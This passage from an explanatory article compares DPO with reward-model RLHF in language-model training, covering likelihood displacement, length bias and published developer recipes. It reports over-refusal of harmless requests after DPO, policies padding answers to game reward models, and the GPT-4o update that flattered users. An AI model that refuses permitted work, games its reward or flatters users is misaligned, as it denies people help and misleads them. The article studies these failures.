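There was no comparison with two-stage RLHF. In principle, a reward model could catch this failure by giving low scores to harmful replies as they appear, but only if it had learned that they are bad. It might not have learned this if most of its training pairs contained two refusals.

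DPO has often improved performance in general chat and on benchmarks, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is usually harmless in those settings. The refusal experiment is a special case because almost any reply that isn't a refusal is bad.

### Remedies for likelihood displacement

A simple remedy, adding the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer (as ORPO also does), prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. DPO also worked without displacement on human-labelled replies from a varied set of models, where the chosen and rejected replies were presumably easier to tell apart.

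Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, changed the loss instead:

L = −log σ(log π(y_c) − log π(y_r) + τ) + β Σ log cosh(½ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)))

The sum covers both answers in the pair. Log cosh is zero at zero and grows equally in both directions, so the second term penalises any change in either answer's probability. With the paper's settings of τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the Suan loss for the earlier pair is about 0.22 if the chosen answer's log-probability rises to −38 and the rejected answer's falls to −50. It is about 0.42 if they fall to −42 and −54. The DPO loss is the same in both cases.

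The first term compares the answers directly, without the reference policy. In this pair the chosen answer led by 5 before training, so the pair's initial weight is only 0.0025, compared with 0.5 under DPO. Training with Suan therefore has little effect on such pairs.

Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned eight base models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters each, then trained them on a publicly available safety dataset. They compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a version of DPO that uses labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. The results are averages over the eight models.

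| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | Quality from 1 to 5 (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

DPO blocked more harmful requests than Suan in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and safety test, although the paper claims superior safety for Suan. Suan offered a better compromise, since it refused far fewer harmless requests and kept the quality of the answers. Answer length may explain both effects. A short refusal tends to have a higher total log-probability than a long harmful reply, so Suan would give many such pairs little weight.

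These results are weaker evidence about displacement itself. Cherednichenko and Klypa plotted the likelihood of the chosen answers only for Gemma 2, where it fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan. Yet Gemma 2 over-refused the least of their models after DPO. DPO made their models refuse too often, whereas Razin and colleagues' models refused too rarely, so a fall in the chosen answers' likelihood doesn't by itself determine how behaviour will change.

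The comparison also favoured Suan in some respects. The researchers chose its settings using three of the benchmarks on which they later reported results, but used published defaults for the other methods. One judge model gave all the quality scores, and because computing resources were limited, the researchers trained small adapters on compressed models instead of training all the parameters.

### How each family learns to favour length

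Both kinds of reward can come to favour longer answers. People often prefer the more informative of two answers, which is often the longer one, and a reward model can fit those choices by scoring longer answers higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to pad its answers, since padding is an easy way to raise the score. Gao and colleagues saw policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

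A policy trained with DPO can also become biased towards long answers, even though its training doesn't score any new answers. Its reward is a sum over tokens, so an increase of 0.02 in each token's log-ratio adds 1 to the sum for a 50-token answer and 10 for a 500-token answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted the policy-defined rewards of new answers much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and better when the policy had stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference.

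With a separate reward model, a developer can subtract a charge for each token from the finished model's scores, as Dong and colleagues did. For DPO the charge has to go into the loss. If the KL-regularised objective includes a charge of α per token, DPO's derivation gives

L = −log σ(βh + α(|y_c| − |y_r|))

Here h is the gap between the log-ratios, as before, and |y| is the number of tokens. Suppose α = 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one. Before training, the predicted preference is σ(0.5), or 62%, so the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The policy therefore learns less from preferences that length could explain and more from preferences for the shorter answer.

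This kind of correction improved length-adjusted win rates but didn't stop over-optimisation. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected policy still got worse at high KL divergence and did worse than ordinary DPO at low divergence. SimPO deals with length more directly by averaging over tokens.

### What a developer can see during training

PPO generates answers and measures their KL divergence from the reference model at every step, so a developer can see in the training log when the policy drifts and its answers grow longer. Offline DPO doesn't generate answers during training, so the developer has to pause training and sample answers to check for these changes.

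| Failure | Two-stage RLHF | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Quality falls while the reward improves | Happens. The log shows a rising score and a growing KL divergence | Happens. The log shows a falling loss, and measuring the divergence takes extra sampling |
| Answers become too long | Happens. The log can show it directly | Happens. Only new samples show it |
| The reward model overrates unfamiliar answers | Happens. People or another model must check the top-scoring answers | Has no separate scorer, but unseen answers can gain probability unnoticed |
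| The chosen answer loses probability | Doesn't arise in this form, because the policy trains on its own answers instead of labelled pairs | Happens. The log shows it, but not which answers gained |

Likelihood displacement is the easiest of these to detect. When the probabilities of both answers fall, as in the earlier table, the logged policy-defined rewards would be −0.2 and −0.9 instead of 0.2 and −0.5. The difference is 0.7 in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the difference would miss the change.

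A decline in quality is harder to detect. For the DPO and SLiC policies that Rafailov and colleagues trained, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the policy-defined reward correlated much with win rate. With IPO, larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates, and only this made accuracy seem slightly predictive. Developers therefore have to sample answers and have people, or a judge not used in training, compare them. When β is small, these comparisons need to start early, because many of the policies peaked in quality before training on half of the data.

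## What developers' published training recipes show

Most of the controlled experiments used policies with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Developers' technical reports cover larger training runs and show which methods teams trusted for models they meant to release. But teams rarely train the same final model again with a different method, so their reports seldom show how the alternatives would have performed.

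Meta used two-stage RLHF for Llama 2 in 2023. It collected more than a million human comparisons, trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and applied rejection sampling followed by PPO. For Llama 3, a year later, Meta still collected human comparisons and used a reward model to pick answers for supervised fine-tuning, but it replaced PPO with DPO. It reported trying PPO and finding that DPO needed less computation at large scale and did better on instruction-following tests. Meta also added the supervised loss on the chosen answers to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, which guards against likelihood displacement.

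For Tülu 3, in late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had GPT-4o compare the answers, trained the policy on those comparisons with DPO, and then used PPO to train it on tasks that a program can check. This last stage is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Although programs supplied the rewards, the PPO runs still used a reward model to initialize the value model. Ai2 kept the same order of stages in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), but trained its 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which has no value model and so needed no reward model.

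The table adds later models from *Olmo 3* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The entry for Liquid AI's LFM2 and most of the entry for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 rely on Lambert's summary.

| Model | Date | Source of preferences | Reward for preferences | Optimiser and stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | People | Separate scalar models | Rejection sampling, then PPO |
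| Llama 3 | July 2024 | People | Separate model to select answers, policy-defined for DPO | Rejection sampling and fine-tuning, then DPO, over several rounds |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | GPT-4o | Policy-defined | DPO, then RLVR with PPO |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | A model as judge | Policy-defined | DPO, then RLVR with GRPO |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | A stronger model's answers over a weaker one's | Policy-defined | DPO-style training, no reinforcement learning |
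| Olmo 3 Think | November 2025 | A stronger model's answers over a weaker one's | Policy-defined | DPO, then GRPO with programs and a model as judge |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Partly fresh answers | Policy-defined | Length-normalised DPO, then RLVR |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | People and synthetic safety pairs | Generative reward model | RLVR, then GRPO on preferences, then RLVR |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | Same data as Nemotron 3 Nano | Generative reward model | Reinforcement learning |
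| Nemotron 3.5 | October 2026 | Similar data with new preferences added | Generative reward model with rubric scores | Reinforcement learning of a "teacher" model for chat |

Ai2 and NVIDIA publish unusually complete recipes, so their choices make up much of the table, but the two aren't a random sample of developers.

### Strong answers against weak ones in Olmo 3

Ai2 labeled the answers in Olmo 3 Think's main preference dataset by which model wrote them, without comparing the answers themselves. For each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters. This method assumes that the larger model usually reasons better.

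Ai2 first tried fine-tuning its model further on Qwen3 32B's answers alone, which made the model worse. Training on the same answers helped once Ai2 paired each with a much weaker one. Ai2 calls this approach delta learning, because the difference between the answers matters more than the quality of either.

The DPO gradient suggests why it can work. Habits that the two answers share receive opposite pushes, which partly cancel, leaving mostly the difference between strong and weak reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answer to subtract, so it copies the chosen answer's habits along with its reasoning.

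The labels will sometimes be wrong, since a small model can solve an easy problem that a large one gets wrong. Ai2 filtered the chosen answers for topic and for mentions of other developers' models, but did not filter the rejected ones. It also found that training on too much of the data hurt performance, so it tuned the size of the dataset. This fits the earlier finding that many DPO policies peak before they have trained on half of their data.

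The scores after each stage show what DPO contributed to the 32-billion-parameter model. Olmo 3.1 continued the reinforcement-learning run from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL (Olmo 3) | After longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
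| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in programming and a good part of the improvement in mathematics. It slightly lowered the model's score for following precise instructions, which reinforcement learning then raised by more than 30 points. DPO also raised the chat score by 9.5 points, but the longer reinforcement-learning run erased that gain, even though about a fifth of its prompts were general chat. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower the chat score, which rose a little during this stage in the 7-billion-parameter model.

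Ai2 also ran reinforcement learning directly after supervised fine-tuning, without DPO in between, and got smaller improvements. Few published recipes include a test of the alternative. The result supports using DPO before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show which of the two methods would be better alone.

The dataset's answers came from other developers' models, but Olmo 3's supervised stage had already trained it on reasoning from DeepSeek R1 and from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model. Qwen3's answers were therefore probably closer to Olmo 3's own outputs than they would have been without that training, so their use may not conflict with the experiments where pairs close to the starting policy worked best.

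### A generative reward model in Nemotron 3

NVIDIA kept human preferences and a separate reward model when training Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 30 billion parameters. The company trained the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to act as a judge, using human annotations, votes from the public Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety pairs.

The judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives three numbers. Two are helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. The third is a ranking from 1, meaning that the first answer is far better, to 6, meaning that the second is. NVIDIA trained the judge itself with GRPO, using the reward

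R = −10 × (format error) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

If the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the judge gives 5, 2 and 1, its reward is −2. Breaking the required format lowers the reward by another 10 points.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* justifies this design by citing research in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry models and were harder to exploit. However, Lambert found that generative models still tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks, and NVIDIA published no run that used a scalar model instead.

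During policy training, each prompt gets 16 answers. NVIDIA arranges them in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, and its reward is the average of its two scores.

When two answers get equal scores, the method uses the ranking to break the tie. If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, the rewards from that comparison become 5.5 and 2.5. If the answers score 4 and 3, the gap stays at 1 whatever the ranking. The reward gap can therefore be larger between answers that the judge found equally helpful than between answers that it scored differently.

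The later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares all pairs of answers to get a better signal, which requires more comparisons. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA compares every answer with one fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. Like the circular method, this needs one comparison per answer, but an answer's score no longer depends on whether its neighbour in the circle is weak or strong. The comparisons could become less informative if the policy came to beat Gemma's answer almost every time.

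The judge is given only the final answer, but NVIDIA found that the hidden reasoning before it grew quickly during training. This differs from the problem of a judge that favors long answers, because the judge's score doesn't depend directly on the length of the reasoning. NVIDIA added a length correction within each group of 16 answers. The answer with the shortest reasoning gains half a point relative to the one with the longest, and the same applies to the length of the final answer. An answer can earn another half-point for being shortest on either measure, but only if its quality score is in about the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

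Lambert's lecture lists Nemotron 3, released in December 2025, as an example of mixed preference optimization, an offline stage that combines DPO with binary classifier optimization on data scored by a generative reward model. But according to NVIDIA's report on the Nano model, the released version doesn't rely on DPO. The lecture's description better fits *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that also handles images, video and sound. Its training included a mixed stage of this kind, with labels based on whether answers were correct.

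NVIDIA tested DPO on Nemotron 3 Nano to stop it from calling tools it didn't have. The model generated 32 solutions to each of 2,000 problems, and NVIDIA labelled them by whether they were correct and whether they called a missing tool. Training took 50 steps of 128 pairs, or 6,400 pairs if none repeated. The training objective included the supervised loss with a weight of 0.2, the same weight Meta had used.

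| Test without tools | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False tool calls before | False tool calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.9% | 84.6% | 1.25% | 0% |
| GPQA (science) | 65.2% | 69.2% | 8.33% | 0.7% |

The fall in false tool calls on GPQA is the clearest result. AIME has only 30 problems, so its gain is about one more problem solved. NVIDIA left DPO out of the release because reinforcement learning had already reached comparable performance.

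### What checkable answers and rubrics have taken over

Human preferences once had to cover everything from arithmetic to tone, but programs now usually score answers that can be checked. Nemotron 3 Nano's RLVR stages use roughly 350,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science questions, formatting, instruction following and tool use. A language model grades about 15,000 of them, and the rest are checked with programs or answer keys.

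The mix for Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning is similar. Of its roughly 105,000 prompts, about 80% concern mathematics, programming or precise instructions. The other 20% are general chat, where Qwen3 32B gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Many of the chat prompts come with a reference answer it can use for comparison, so perhaps 7% of all prompts have nothing to check the answer against.

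Checks can also cover tasks outside mathematics. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, the reward for transcribing speech is 1 minus the word error rate, so a transcript with 5% of its words wrong earns 0.95. Other checks test whether the model found the right point on a computer screen. About 4,000 unanswerable or mismatched examples train the model to abstain when it lacks evidence.

However, a program can check only what somebody has defined. In one task, Nemotron 3 Nano has to summarize a document in a fixed data format. The policy receives the reward if the format is right, whatever the summary contains, so other parts of training have to make the summary accurate.

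Some answers can't simply be checked as right or wrong, but can be judged on something more specific than general preference. For these, developers can use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and have a judge score the answer on each one. For advice about a medicine, the criteria might be that the answer states the maximum dose, mentions dangerous combinations and uses plain language. Scores of 5, 2 and 5 average 4, and the 2 shows that the answer is weak on dangerous combinations. NVIDIA used the mean of such scores for Nemotron 3.5 instead of one overall score. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V3.2, both from 2025, also used rubrics for general tasks.

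A rubric makes it harder for one attractive quality, such as confidence, to raise the whole score. Someone still has to choose the right criteria, and if the scores are simply averaged, a missing safety warning counts no more than clumsy wording.

Developers still use human preferences mostly for open-ended conversation, creative writing, tone, and the balance between caution and helpfulness, where people's reactions are a large part of what "better" means. NVIDIA still trained the Nemotron 3.5 teacher for chat mainly by RLHF, and collected new preference data for this.

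For its safety preference data, NVIDIA paired a safe answer with an unsafe one when the request was harmful, and a helpful answer with a needless refusal when it was harmless. The reward model therefore learns about both errors, and the pairs avoid the comparisons between two refusals that made models less safe in Razin and colleagues' DPO experiment.

Even when developers use preference training more narrowly, it still interacts with the other stages. NVIDIA ran the preference stage for Nemotron-Cascade 2 only in the mode where the model reasons before answering. Including the other mode helped training converge and slightly improved some benchmarks, but it made the model significantly worse at following instructions.

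### Memory and sampling

A model in training needs far more memory than a frozen one, so comparing PPO and DPO by the number of models they hold in memory, four and two, can mislead. A common set-up uses 16 bytes for each trained parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser's records and a more precise copy of the weight. A frozen parameter needs only two bytes. The table applies these figures to models with 7 billion parameters each and leaves out the memory for processing text.

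| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference policy, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with checking programs and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB |

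By this count, removing the value model saves much more memory than removing the reference policy. Storing the reference probabilities saves 14 of 126 GB, or 11%, close to the 10% that Meng and colleagues measured when they dropped the reference policy. Lambert's estimate of about 50% would be right if the two copies of the weights took up most of the memory, for example when a developer trains only a small adapter and loads the reference policy separately.

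Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on checkable tasks fits the third row. Ai2 removed the KL penalty and reported no over-optimisation or instability as a result. A program that compares answers with a key is harder to exploit than a learned reward, so the penalty is less necessary.

InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, whereas Nemotron 3 Nano's generative judge has about eight times as many parameters as the policy. At two bytes per parameter, the judge's weights alone take 470 GB.

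Sampling usually takes more computation than training. Olmo 3's reasoning answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the program that updated the policy spent 75% of its time waiting for them. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ai2 used seven machines to generate answers and two to train, and estimates that generation took about 14 times as much computation as training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it used 20 machines to generate and eight to train, and estimates a ratio of about 5, though the calculation that gives 14 for the smaller model would give 10 here if the waiting time were the same. Each graphics processor that generated answers for the smaller model held its own copy of the policy, so reinforcement learning needs more memory in practice than the memory table shows.

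Better software shortens training runs considerably. Answers vary in length, and waiting for the longest one in each batch before starting the next could have wasted up to 54% of Ai2's generating capacity. Ai2 instead started a new answer as soon as another finished. This and other changes cut one run from about 15 days to six.

DPO needs answers too, but a developer can generate them once and reuse them. Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs required 400,000 answers, and Ai2 could try different learning rates and dataset sizes on the same pairs. Reinforcement learning has to generate new answers for every trial. NVIDIA's small DPO test on Nemotron 3 Nano used 64,000 answers, about as many as its reinforcement learning used in 31 steps of 2,048 answers each.

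### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Developers of closed models disclose much less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, names human feedback, Constitutional AI and training on selected character traits. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Neither document names the loss or gives the number of human comparisons, so outsiders can't tell whether a direct alignment method was used.

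OpenAI published its most informative account of its training method after a faulty update to GPT-4o. The update, released on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, describes the company's general method as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

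The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes reward agreement. OpenAI judged that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

A change in weights can have this effect even when each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 4 and a flattering one 3, while user ratings give them 1 and 3. The candid answer ranks higher on the main signal alone, but with equal weights it scores 2.5 and the flattering answer scores 3. The flattering answer ranks higher whenever the main signal has less than two thirds of the weight.

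The model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model. The user trials measured something close to what the new signal rewarded, so they were poorly suited to revealing the problem.

This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and OpenAI has not published experiments that remove one signal at a time. The case shows a reward rising while quality fell, but it is little help in choosing between the two families. A model trained with DPO or KTO on the same thumbs-up ratings would also have learned to favor agreement with users. Because the signals were separate, OpenAI could at least inspect and change the weight given to each.

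### Whether DPO gives a solid model but not the best one

Lambert concludes in his 2026 lecture that DPO is a path to a "good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it works well in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner ones. He also thinks most laboratories have the engineers to use methods with higher peak performance.

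The recipes give this some support. Olmo 3 improved further when reinforcement learning followed DPO, and NVIDIA used reinforcement learning for its released preference stages. Lambert also helped build the Tülu and Olmo models, so he has seen many training runs that were never published.

Yet the move away from DPO coincided with a move towards checkable rewards, longer reasoning and much more computation. Olmo 3.1's largest gain was in following precise instructions, and it came from training on thousands of prompts with programs that verify each constraint, information that DPO's pairs did not include. A fairer test would train DPO on fresh answers labelled by the same programs, with the same amount of computation. NVIDIA's tool experiment came closest to this, and the two approaches had comparable results.

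Meta's report that DPO worked better than PPO on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also counts against a general rule. But Meta published few details of the comparison, and reinforcement learning algorithms and software have improved since 2024. Lambert's judgement is a reasonable description of what well-resourced teams now do. The recipes can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the older data and smaller budgets that often come with it.
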